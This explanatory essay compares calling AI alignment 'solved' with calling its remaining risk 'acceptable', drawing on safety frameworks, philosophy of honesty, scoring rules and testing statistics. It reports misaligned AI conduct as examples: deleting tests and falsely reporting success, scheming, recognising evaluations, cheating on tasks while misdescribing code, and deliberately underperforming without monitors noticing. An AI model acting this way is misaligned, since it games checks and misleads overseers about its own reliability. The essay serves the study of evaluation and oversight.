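# Is it more honest to call AI alignment an acceptable risk than a solved problem?

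## What do "solved alignment" and "acceptable risk" mean?

An AI system is aligned if it tries to do what its developers and users legitimately intend, including in situations its training did not cover. AI alignment is also the name of the research field that works towards this. Some people ask whether anyone has solved alignment. Others ask how much danger a particular system still poses after its developer has taken precautions, and whether that danger is acceptable. The companies that build the most capable models mostly write about alignment in the second way, and people disagree about whether that wording is candid or just convenient.

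Misalignment is a system's pursuit of aims, or use of means, that its developers would reject if they fully understood them. Honest mistakes do not count. A coding assistant that writes a faulty function has made a mistake. A coding assistant that cannot get its program past a test, deletes the test and then reports success is misaligned, because it reached the target by a route its developer would have forbidden. (Some writers measure alignment against human values at large. Van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable Misalignment*, do so for robots that keep learning after they leave the factory, and they then face the further questions of whose values count and who gets to choose them. The narrower yardstick here is what developers and users legitimately intend.)

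Even a complete solution to alignment would leave some risk, because an aligned system can still misread an X-ray or follow a legitimate instruction that turns out to be a bad one. For this reason, *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) rejects the habit of treating alignment as a kind of safety and argues that even an aligned system needs a risk assessment.

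### Where a model's aims come from

Ordinary software consists of instructions that one programmer writes and another can read. Developers train large AI models instead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 contributors, describes this process in stages. Developers begin with a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections, each with a numerical strength called a weight. In the first stage, pre-training, they feed the network billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or sound. When the model makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Through these adjustments, the network picks up patterns that nobody coded by hand.

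The second stage, post-training, turns this broad base into a usable product. Developers train the model further on chosen examples and use reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones, often based on human judgements.

Nobody types an aim into the model during this process. A developer may write down the character it hopes the model will have. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, mentions a public "Constitution" for the company's Claude models. But that document describes what the company wants, and the weights that training produces may not match it.

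Training rewards outputs, and different aims can lead to the same outputs. Suppose a developer trains a customer-service model on the ratings that customers leave. The resulting model might aim to fix the customer's problem, or it might aim to get a high rating. As long as customers can tell whether their problem is fixed, the two models behave alike and earn the same rewards. They behave differently only when a customer can't tell, and by then the model may be in use. The developer can never tell from the ratings which of the two it has built.

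Developers would be able to settle what a model's aims are by looking inside it if anyone could read what is there. Interpretability researchers are trying to translate a model's weights into human terms, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still describes the inner workings of models as poorly understood. Developers therefore infer a model's aims largely from its behaviour, roughly as an employer infers a new hire's motives, but without the advantage of dealing with another human being.

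### Three meanings of "solved"

"Solved" might mean a mathematical proof that one model, with its current weights, will not pursue aims its developers would reject. The proof would cover only that model, so the developer would need a new proof after the next round of training.

Solved alignment might instead mean having a method that reliably produces aligned systems, so that no serious doubt about their aims remains. Pasteurisation is solved in this sense. A dairy follows a process that people understand well enough to trust, without having to prove anything about each carton of milk.

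Or it might mean a record so good that nobody worries any more. Most people have never thought about a lift's brakes, because they have taken lifts all their lives without an accident.

From here on, "solved alignment" means the second of these, that a method reliably produces aligned systems. A proof about a single model is narrower than what people usually mean by the problem being solved. A clean record has a different weakness, because people can stop worrying for bad reasons. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point to aviation, where engineers call an engine safe because of the decisions they made throughout its design, and test flights without a crash are only part of their argument. AI adds a complication, because models increasingly distinguish test settings from real use, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. This ability, called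 evaluation awareness, means that good behaviour in tests may not represent behaviour elsewhere, so a clean record is weaker evidence if the system could tell it was being tested.

Some definitions of "solve" are less demanding. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Carlsmith writes about superintelligent AI, meaning AI with cognitive abilities vastly better than any human's. He counts the problem as solved once people have built such agents, can safely draw out their main beneficial abilities, and have gained access to the main benefits of superintelligence. They must do all this without a "loss of control", in which AI systems that nobody intended to seek power end up as the dominant actors on the planet. He distinguishes solving the problem from "handling" it, where people build such agents and avoid disaster but never become able to use their main abilities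 safely, and from "avoiding" it, where people don't build them at all.

Carlsmith also lists stricter standards that he does not require: safety that holds up for the most powerful AI anyone could ever build, permanent safety, and "complete alignment", an extreme degree of perfection in a system's motives. People could therefore solve alignment in his sense and later lose control of AI, which he grants sounds strange. If a company announced that it had solved alignment, the public would surely take that to promise more than Carlsmith's definition does. A speaker who uses "solved" in a weak sense can therefore be accurate by their own definition and still mislead nearly everyone listening.

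### The vocabulary of risk

The language of acceptable risk comes from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Its terms are easiest to learn through a familiar example, and the children's playground used by van Lier and colleagues can illustrate all of them.

Feakins and colleagues use a definition of **risk** from safety engineering, which combines the probability of a harm with its severity. On a playground, a grazed knee is likely but trivial and a broken neck is very unlikely but terrible, so an assessor has to consider both probability and severity. The word also has a second meaning, which can cause confusion. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that one widely used international standard defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, including good effects. They give priority to a safety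 standard that counts harm to people. A company that uses the organisational definition may be looking after its own goals, and it could truthfully say "we manage our risks" even if other people were harmed.

**Residual risk** is the potential for harm that remains after safeguards are in place. For example, children will still sometimes fall from a low climbing frame with soft ground beneath it. In AI, Feakins and colleagues cite a training technique, presented by OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, that reduced the risk of scheming (a model's covert pursuit of its own aims) from over 10% to under 1%. The developer may decide to accept the residual risk.

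**Acceptable risk** is residual risk that someone has judged tolerable, as a town does when it opens a playground knowing that a child will eventually break an arm there. Acceptable-risk framing describes safety as a level of remaining risk judged tolerable, without claiming that the problem has gone away. Feakins and colleagues show that this judgement can't always be made by multiplying probability by severity and accepting any result below some threshold. If the harm is the end of humanity, its severity looks infinite, so even a negligible probability gives an infinite product. British safety regulation uses a different test, which requires developers to make risk "as low as reasonably practicable" by reducing it until the next improvement would cost grossly more than it gained. That test gives usable answers about when to stop spending on safety, but the risk left at that point may not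 be small.

Van Lier and colleagues set three conditions for acceptable risk. The harm must have credible limits; whoever tolerates the risk must be able to justify that decision publicly, including who bears the risk; and the assessment must stay open to change. They state that a low probability does not make a catastrophic or irreversible harm acceptable. The third condition makes a safety statement a **revisable claim**, one that its author publishes expecting that new evidence may change it. They again use playgrounds as an example. As summers have grown hotter, children have burned themselves on equipment that nobody used to consider a burn hazard.

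**Layered safeguards** are several protections used together so that one can catch what another misses. On the playground these are the low frame, the soft ground and the parent on the bench. Engineers call this approach defence-in-depth, and *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) contrasts it with an older picture of alignment research as the search for *the* solution. The case for layers is that no single technique guarantees enough safety. In tests reported in a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), sophisticated attackers got past models' safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts, which suggests how unreliable one layer could be. That figure measures deliberate misuse by people, not misalignment. Layers help only to the extent that they fail for different reasons.

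A **safety case** is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. For the playground, it would use inspection records and fall heights to argue that the frame is safe enough for children aged five to twelve with an adult nearby. Feakins and colleagues report that Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the practice in 1965, and they cite evidence from 2014 that three quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in one standard notation. In those industries, the safety case starts at the design stage and continues until the machine is scrapped. The playground's case would not cover the same frame on a school roof, and an AI developer's case is likewise limited to its stated setting.

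In a **risk report**, a developer estimates the catastrophic risk from its models, defends that estimate, and explains why it is going ahead despite the remaining risk. Anthropic has committed to publishing one every three to six months.

### How the companies write about it

Risk reports and safety cases belong to a larger type of document, the frontier safety framework, where "frontier" means the most capable models of the day. A company uses the framework to set out in advance which dangerous abilities it will test for, what protections it will add if it finds them, and in most cases when it would stop. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, proposed the idea in 2023, and the first company published such a policy that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), last revised that December, compares the policies of twelve companies, including Anthropic,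 OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

Nine of the twelve policies define capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model would pose severe risk and need new protections. All twelve describe safeguards for models in use and include provisions for revising the policy. Eight include conditions for halting development.

METR says the purpose of these policies is to keep the risks of advanced models "at an acceptable level", but notes that there is no consensus, or even a clear framework, for determining what that level is. The companies use similar language. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels". OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* commits the company to holding back very capable models until its safeguards "sufficiently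 minimize" the risk of severe harm. In May 2026, OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how its practices correspond to new legal requirements and includes a section headed "Systemic risk acceptance determination".

Governments have taken up the same approach. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and define thresholds for catastrophic risk. The European Union's AI Act goes further, requiring providers of the systems it classes as high-risk to judge the residual risk acceptable. But as van Lier and colleagues point out, the Act doesn't fully determine how they should do so, and NIST, the American standards agency, deliberately leaves the tolerable level of risk for others to set in its risk framework.

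The vagueness matters most for misalignment. Most of the twelve policies in METR's comparison focus on misuse, such as building a biological weapon or mounting a cyberattack. Only three (Google DeepMind's, Naver's and xAI's) list misalignment or loss of control by name among the dangers they cover. Anthropic and OpenAI have since given the subject its own heading in their 2026 documents, but that is not the same as setting a limit on the risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one company's framework at 4% for how it set its risk tolerance. It called the framework's references to "acceptable" risk vague and discretionary, and found no criteria for accepting a risk of misalignment. The reviewers wanted a stated maximum, ideally as a probability and a severity.

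Anthropic's wording has also changed. The 2026 policy says that the earlier one promised to reduce the absolute risk from the company's models to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did, and that the company no longer makes this promise unilaterally. The company now commits to estimating the risk that remains after its precautions and explaining whether the benefits justify it. In some circumstances it may also argue from **marginal risk**, the risk one developer adds beyond what other developers' systems already pose. Marginal risk can be small even when the total is alarming, so readers have to check which one a company is calling acceptable.

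Both terms can mislead. Calling alignment "solved" risks overclaiming, which means asserting more safety, or more certainty about safety, than the evidence supports. Calling the risk "acceptable" sounds like a measurement, but it is a decision, and the people who live with the consequences may have had no part in making it. Which term is more honest with the public depends on what developers know about their models today.

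## Why might a statement of risk be more honest than a claim of success?

Developers know a fair amount about how their models behave and much less about why. The case for risk language is that it lets them tell the public exactly that. It has four premises:

1. No developer can at present prove that a model is aligned, or offer other evidence good enough to remove serious doubt.
2. People should assert only what they have grounds for.
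3. Developers have some evidence about how likely their models are to cause harm, they rely on several safeguards at once, and they expect to change their minds. A safety claim that gives a probability, describes the safeguards and stays open to revision therefore matches what they know and do.
4. Demanding a solution rewards any developer willing to claim one falsely.

If these are right, a developer who states a risk is speaking more honestly than one who announces that it has solved alignment.

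Premise 1 has to cover other grounds for believing that a model is aligned, as well as proof. A dairy can honestly call its milk safe without proof, and developers could do the same for their models if they knew in some other way that they were aligned. Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* supports the premise with a sharper version of the customer-service problem, arguing that no test can distinguish a model that tells the truth from one that will do so only until it gains power. This rules out proof by testing, but a determined sceptic could raise a similar doubt about tomorrow's milk, so the premise also needs evidence that developers' other grounds are weak.

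Premise 4 is about listeners, while the first three tell a developer how to speak. Someone could accept those three and still doubt that public demands tempt anyone to lie, but there is some evidence of the temptation. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that Anthropic's earlier policy, which he helped to replace, put "distortive pressure" on the company's risk assessment. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, this could happen because declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would have triggered very burdensome precautions, which gave the company a reason not to declare it. However, that pressure came from a demand for precautions, and a demand for solved alignment might work differently.

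This conclusion is only about honesty. A driver who tells his passengers that he has had four drinks is being honest, but they can still refuse to ride with him. Similarly, two people can both be honest and agree that a model carries a 2% chance of disaster, yet disagree about whether to release it. To conclude that the risk is acceptable, a developer also has to make a value judgment that tests of the model can't settle, such as that its benefits are worth a 2% chance of disaster.

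### How good do the grounds have to be?

Philosophers disagree about how much Premise 2 requires. Timothy Williamson defends the knowledge norm, that one must assert something only if one knows it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* sets out the evidence for this view, most of which comes from ordinary conversation. "How do you know?" is a fair reply to a claim, even if the speaker never mentioned knowing anything. A speaker who then answers "well, probably" has retreated to a weaker claim. The sentence "Dogs bark, but I don't know that they do" sounds absurd, although both halves could be true. "We have solved alignment, but we don't know whether our models are aligned" sounds absurd in the same way.

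Suppose a friend holds one of a million lottery tickets. Many people think it would be wrong to tell her before the draw that her ticket will lose, because they don't know that, however likely it is. They can tell her that it will almost certainly lose. On this view, even a developer who was 99.9% sure that a model was aligned should give that probability rather than say that the model is aligned.

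Other philosophers think Williamson asks for too much. Igor Douven and Jennifer Lackey require only that a claim be credible or reasonable to believe, which would allow the flat statement about the lottery ticket. It would also allow "our model is aligned" from a developer with very strong evidence. Matthew Weiner requires only that the claim be true. Sanford Goldberg thinks the standard depends on what listeners need and how good the available information is. For AI these considerations conflict, because listeners facing a possible catastrophe need a high standard, but nobody has high-quality information about a model's aims, which would lower the standard.

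The argument for risk language doesn't depend on Williamson being right. If developers' evidence is as poor as premise 1 says, then "solved" fails the weaker tests of credibility and reasonable belief too. (It could pass Weiner's by luck.)

A developer that says flatly "The chance of disaster is 2%" needs grounds for it just as much as one that says alignment is "solved". "Our best estimate is 2%" is a safer statement because it claims only what the company thinks, which the company can know. The listener still has to work out whether the company is any good at estimating.

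Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, explains how listeners get information from a vague answer. He treats conversation as cooperative, with rules that speakers expect each other to follow. Speakers should not say what they believe is false or lack adequate evidence for (the maxims of quality), and they should be as informative as the conversation requires (a maxim of quantity). Sometimes a speaker can't do both. In Grice's example, two people are planning a trip through France, and one asks where a friend lives. The other replies, "Somewhere in the South of France." This is less specific than the first person needs, so they conclude that the other doesn't know the town.

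Readers can infer from a wide risk estimate, such as "somewhere between 0.1% and 10%", roughly how much the developer knows as well as how worried it is. But they draw that conclusion only because they assume the developer is sharing everything it knows. If the developer is withholding a narrower estimate, the wide range misleads them, even though it is true.

### True statements that mislead

Honesty can mean not lying, not misleading people, or volunteering what they need to know. A statement of risk meets the first standard, which is the least demanding, better than it meets the other two.

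*Lying, Misleading, and Negligent Falsehood* (Saul, 2021) defines a lie as a statement that the speaker knows to be false and makes to deceive. A deliberately misleading statement is true, but the speaker uses it to lead the audience to a false belief. A review of Saul's book *Lying, Misleading, and What is Said* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews repeats her best-known example, Bill Clinton's "There is no improper relationship". The present tense made the sentence true if his affair with Monica Lewinsky had ended by then.

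Saul adds examples in which nobody means to deceive. In one, Fred, a public health official, knows about a shortage of COVID-19 tests. He truthfully announces that confirmed cases are falling, and doesn't consider that people who don't know about the shortage will take this as good news. Saul calls this negligent misleading. Repeating a false rumour about case numbers without checking it would have been a negligent falsehood.

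An AI developer could easily find itself in Fred's position if it reported that a model never schemed during testing but left out that the model could often tell when it was being tested. The report would be true, but it would reassure most readers more than it should. Careful wording doesn't fully prevent this problem. In another of Saul's examples, Fred explains the shortage properly, but someone cuts the explanation from the interview before it goes viral. Someone could easily shorten "Very low risk, subject to the following uncertainties" in the same way.

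Philosophers disagree about whether it matters that the developer in this example avoided an outright lie. Webber (2023) argues that an ideally honest person regards lies as generally worse than attempts to mislead with true statements, which would make a soothing but accurate risk statement better than a false claim of success. Saul, in *Just go ahead and lie*, argues that misleading someone is no better than lying to them, other things being equal, and that outside a few special contexts a person who feels they must deceive might as well lie. If Saul is right, a company that chooses the accurate statement because it will soothe people gains nothing morally by the choice. This disagreement doesn't affect a developer who states the risk and takes care that readers understand it, because that developer isn't trying to deceive anyone.

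A risk statement can also mislead by omission. Grice imagines a tutor whose reference for a student seeking a philosophy job praises only the student's English and his attendance at tutorials. The reader concludes that the student is no good at philosophy, since the tutor must know and has chosen not to say. Hiring committees can draw this inference because they know what such a letter ought to contain. Members of the public don't know what ought to be in a risk report, so they may not notice an omission. The most useful sentence for them may be "we have not solved alignment", which developers can assert on much firmer grounds than any percentage estimate of risk. A company could publish a long and accurate discussion of residual risk without saying this plainly.

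### What a forecaster gains by honesty

Weather forecasters have a way of making honesty pay. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, was worried that forecasters at the US Weather Bureau would play whatever system their employers used to grade them. He proposed a penalty based on the squared gap between the forecast and what happened. In the simplest version, an event counts as 1 if it occurs and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gave a 30% chance of rain gets a penalty of 0.7² = 0.49 if it rains and 0.3² = 0.09 if it stays dry. (Brier also counted the forecast of no rain, which doubles every figure.)

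Now take a developer who believes that a model has a 2% chance of causing a disaster. If it reports 2%, its expected penalty is

0.02 × 0.98² + 0.98 × 0.02² = 0.0196.

Under a squared-error penalty, if a developer believes the chance of disaster is 2% but reports zero, the penalty is 1 if the disaster happens and 0 otherwise, so the expected penalty is 0.02 × 1 = 0.0200. Reporting 2% gives a slightly lower expected penalty of 0.0196. More generally, for a believed chance *p* and a reported chance *r*, the expected penalty is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*r* − *p*)², which is smallest when *r* equals *p*. Exaggerating the danger raises the expected penalty as much as understating it by the same amount.

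The logarithmic score is harsher. Its penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A forecaster who calls an event impossible gives it a probability of zero, so the penalty is infinite if it happens.

| Report, when the developer believes 2% | Brier: no disaster | Brier: disaster | Brier: expected | Log: no disaster | Log: disaster | Log: expected |
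|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1 | 0.0200 | 0 | unlimited | unlimited |
| 2% | 0.0004 | 0.9604 | 0.0196 | 0.020 | 3.91 | 0.098 |
| 10% | 0.0100 | 0.8100 | 0.0260 | 0.105 | 2.30 | 0.149 |

Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule "strictly proper" if a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting their true belief. Both of these rules are strictly proper. Brier wrote that a forecaster was "fooling nobody but himself" if he put down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them.

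So a developer who cares about its expected score does better to state the risk it believes in than to claim there is none. This supports the argument, but the advantage may matter little in practice. On the Brier score it is only 0.0004, and in the 98 cases out of 100 where there is no disaster, the developer that reported zero scores better. Over a long run of similar forecasts the honest developer would score better, because a single disaster wipes out what the other gained from 99 uneventful forecasts. Weather forecasters get that long run because they make new forecasts every day. There is no long run for a catastrophe that could happen only once, and if it does happen, it will be too late for the score to do any good.

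The logarithmic score doesn't solve this problem, because its penalty is unlimited only for a report of exactly zero. A developer that believes the risk is 2% but reports one in a million has an expected penalty of about 0.28, which is higher than the 0.098 it would expect from reporting 2%, but still small.

Track records on other questions don't help much either. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay about forecasts of human extinction, compares two imaginary forecasters. Both always know the true probability of an event, but one never reports anything below 1%. The essay calculates that being 95% sure of telling them apart would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts by the logarithmic score, and a trillion by the Brier score.

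In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock suggest a partial substitute called reciprocal scoring, in which top forecasters earn points for predicting each other's judgements. This allows scoring without waiting for the event. But forecasters who share a mistake can still predict each other well, and once someone has published an average, the easy strategy is to stay close to it.

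### The position in OpenAI's words

Much of the argument appears in OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025). OpenAI writes, "We treat safety as a science", meaning that it learns from deploying models as well as from theory. The company is cautious about assuming that current training methods will produce "alignment by default". It believes that more intelligent models can help to align superintelligence, but adds that this is "not yet proven".

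The company says that probably no single safeguard is the "solution", and it combines several, as the aerospace and nuclear industries do. It trains models to follow safety values and withstand hostile inputs, monitors them after release, and maintains information security. It designed its Preparedness Framework to be revised so that obsolete methods wouldn't become fixed in it. The company also admits, "We don't know all the answers. We don't even have all the questions."

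This fits premise 3 well, apart from the probabilities. OpenAI says that stacking safeguards reduces the odds of a failure getting through, but it doesn't say what the odds are. A reader learns that the company is uncertain but can't tell whether it is worried about one chance in ten or one in ten thousand.

The page also defends releasing each new system, a policy that uncertainty alone doesn't support. OpenAI at first held back GPT-2, an early language model, when it expected advanced AI to arrive in one sudden jump. It now expects a series of gradually more useful systems, so it argues that releasing each one helps people learn how to make the next one safe. Someone who admitted the same doubts about alignment but still expected a jump would keep models in the laboratory for longer. OpenAI acknowledges that people disagreed about the release of ChatGPT for this reason.

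### When the honest answer is "we do not know"

Risk language is more honest than "solved" only if the developer states the risk it believes. A company that believes the risk is 10% and publishes 2% has lied, in language that people associate with candour. The lie is also harder to catch. One clear case of a model working against its developer would refute "we have solved alignment", whereas an estimate of 2% is compatible with a disaster happening or not happening. This weakens premise 4. Demanding a solution may tempt developers to make false claims, but accepting risk estimates may tempt them to give false numbers, which outsiders have fewer ways to expose. Outsiders have a better chance if the developer publishes its reasoning and evidence along with the figure.

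It may be unclear what a company believes about the risk. If its researchers' private estimates run from 0.1% to 20%, publishing a single figure would give the false impression that they agree.

If the risk can't be estimated reliably, "we do not know" could be more honest than calling alignment either an acceptable risk or a solved problem. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues this bluntly, describing subjective probabilities as "feelings dressed up as numbers". An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from thousands of similar drivers, and an astronomer can extrapolate from small asteroid impacts to large ones. Human extinction caused by AI has no past cases to count and no agreed theory to calculate from. In a months-long forecasting tournament in late 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of such an extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median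 expert forecaster put it at 0.38%. Participants tried to persuade each other, but few changed their minds.

That objection is weaker against a developer's estimate for one model over the next few months. The developer can test the model, watch it at work and check what it can do, so the estimate can rest on more than intuition. But the evidence may still be inconclusive. Karnofsky describes a "grey zone" in which a company can't make a good case that a risk is low or show that it is high. In his example, which concerns misuse, Anthropic added protections in May 2025 because it could no longer argue convincingly that the relevant risk was low. More than nine months later, after considerable work that included a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, so calling the risk either low or high would have been overclaiming.

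But saying "we do not know" can also be a way to avoid the question. People almost always know something about a risk, and a developer whose staff are privately alarmed would mislead people by pleading ignorance. It would be better to say what range the evidence allows and why nobody can narrow it. The developer still has to decide whether to release the model, and that decision is harder to defend after saying "we do not know". This may be one reason companies prefer to publish an estimate.

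An honest range is difficult to reward. Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, study forecasters whose honest belief is a range. Suppose a developer thinks the chance of disaster is between 1% and 20%. Reporting 1% has a better expected score than reporting 20% if the true figure is 1%, but a worse one if the true figure is 20%. The developer therefore has no single expected score to compare reports by and can't tell which would serve it best. In line with earlier impossibility results, they show that no scoring rule can guarantee an honest range if the forecaster knows nothing about how anyone will use it.

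The proposed solution is for the decision maker to announce first how it will use the range it receives. A regulator could say, for instance, that it will plan for the top of the range or for the average. But if it commits to one method, a developer can tailor its report to that method. The regulator therefore announces several methods and the probability of using each, then picks one at random. A developer then gets its best expected score by reporting its whole range truthfully, including the end it would prefer not to publish.

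## Can a developer prove that a model is aligned?

To refute premise 1, a developer would need a proof that its model is aligned, or evidence so strong that nobody could seriously doubt it. Testing is the obvious source of such evidence, because a developer can run a model thousands of times before release and watch what it does.

### What a clean test record shows

Suppose a model takes 10,000 tests and misbehaves in none of them. Assume that it misbehaves with the same probability, *p*, each time and that the tests are independent. Its chance of getting through *n* tests without a failure is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves reasonably open, statisticians usually ask what value of *p* would make that record a 5% fluke:

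(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

By what statisticians call the rule of three, a developer whose model passes 10,000 tests without a failure can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below 3 in 10,000. If people use the model a million times a day, that rate would mean 300 failures a day. The real number could be zero, but a model that failed 300 times a day would still have had a 5% chance of passing every test.

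Society might tolerate 300 failures a day if the worst of them was a deleted software test. But if a single failure could be catastrophic, the developer would need about 110 billion tests without a failure to show, with the same confidence, that a year of such use carries less than a 1% chance of a catastrophe.

Aircraft software engineers faced this problem decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A tester would expect to wait more than a million years to see one copy fail, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. Fixing bugs during testing doesn't make the method practical. In one real program, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% as programmers removed the first few bugs. Butler and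 Finelli calculated that even if this progress continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, an international safety standard, also recognises that testing can hardly demonstrate such extreme reliability.

AI developers do have one advantage over aircraft engineers, because they can test a model much faster than people use it. Butler and Finelli note that if a system handles only one input a month and a tester can check each input in a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would meet their target. A rich AI company could perhaps run three million tests without a failure, which would lower the number of possible daily failures from 300 to one. But it would have to start again after the next round of training, because the new weights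 would make it a different model.

In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) consider an observer who starts with no opinion about a system and then watches it run for some time without failing. This observer should give even odds that it will run for the same length of time again without failing. A year without failure therefore supports only even odds of another, and anyone who wants better odds needs some other reason to trust the system. Their example of a product that had earned trust was the US Bell telephone network, whose switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage on 15 January 1990.

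A good training method might be another reason to believe that a model is aligned. "Solved alignment" means having a method that reliably produces aligned systems, so a string of successes should be some evidence that the next model will be aligned. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that if a method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and the observer began with no opinion about it, the chance that it will succeed next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten aligned models in a row, the next one still has a one in twelve chance of being misaligned.

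Even this estimate is probably too generous. The formula applies only if each new product resembles the earlier ones, but AI companies release new models because they can do things the old ones couldn't. The developer would also have to know that its previous ten models were aligned. If it had a way to know that, it could check the eleventh the same way.

### When the model recognises the test

All of this arithmetic depends on the tests being a fair sample of real use. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. Engineers know roughly what inputs a flight computer will receive, but users of a general-purpose AI model keep finding new things to do with it. To predict how the model will behave in those new uses, a developer would need a theory of how trained behaviour carries over to new situations, and OpenAI says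 it lacks one.

A developer can narrow the gap by testing on realistic work. OpenAI ran a simulation with more than 54,000 tasks from its internal use of Codex, its coding agent. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the new model received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is good evidence of improvement, but the remaining flags are evidence that the problem hasn't gone away.

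Realistic tasks help less if the model can tell that they are tests. In 2025, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised that researchers were testing it. *'I think you're testing me'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the model told them, "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening."

A year later, the problem affected one of the most impressive alignment results any company had published. After a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target it had permission to attack. The launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time. By the rule of three, 100 cases without a failure would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 3%. A critic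 raised a more serious doubt in *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*. The situation was contrived and probably easy to recognise as a test, and Astra reasoned about how it would be graded in at least half the runs. Six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI revised it to say that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

Measuring evaluation awareness is difficult. Researchers mostly count how often a model mentions being tested in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Forkast reported that Apollo Research found such mentions in 43% of samples from a version of GPT-5.5, 16% from GPT-5.6 Sol, and 41.1% from GPT-6 Astra when it was reasoning at high effort. The lower figure for GPT-5.6 Sol could mean that it recognised fewer tests, or that it recognised them and didn't write this down.

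OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, published in November 2026, reported more signs of evaluation awareness than in GPT-6 Astra. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) predicts that later versions will always detect when they are being tested unless OpenAI changes course. The new model scored about the same as the old one on most alignment tests, which Mowshowitz considers a step backward because he expects the tests to become more misleading as models improve.

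OpenAI's alignment researchers write that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations, though recognising a test does not necessarily change how a model behaves. The effect can be large. In a small experiment in November 2026, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Anthropic's Claude models a task with a tempting way to cheat. In some runs the prompt began with an extra line: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." The line barely affected Claude Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it, but Claude Fable 5.2's rate fell from 34% to 7%.

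The experiment took a couple of days and used one task, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. But the events that led to it show how a clean record can mislead. Fable 5.2 had cheated so rarely on most of peralice's other tests that she wondered whether Anthropic had "solved" straightforward cheating. When an automatic grader flagged some runs, she at first thought the grader was wrong. A closer look showed that the model had misdescribed its own code.

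The rule of three can show how much a clean test record weakens when a model recognises tests. In the worst case, the model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, so only the unrecognised tests carry information about real use. If it recognises 41% of 10,000 tests, about 5,900 useful ones remain, and the upper limit on failures in a million daily uses rises from 300 to about 510. If it recognises 99%, only 100 useful tests remain and the limit is 30,000. If it recognises every test, a clean record sets no limit. The developer doesn't know which case applies, because a model can recognise a test without saying so.

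Models can also distort tests of ability. When OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to do badly on tests, the model could do so without its monitors noticing. OpenAI wrote, in a passage quoted by Transformer, that if the model tried this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". A developer that underestimates a model's abilities will probably take too few precautions with it. Cheating can instead make a model look more capable than it is, and METR (2026) found that its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities depended heavily on how it counted the model's cheating.

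Although tests can't prove that a model is aligned, they are still worth running because they can reveal that it isn't. If a model cheats in a third of its runs, for example, a developer doesn't need statistics to conclude that something is wrong.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

A developer cannot write a program that inspects any possible model and always reports correctly whether it is aligned. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) explains the mathematical proof of this.

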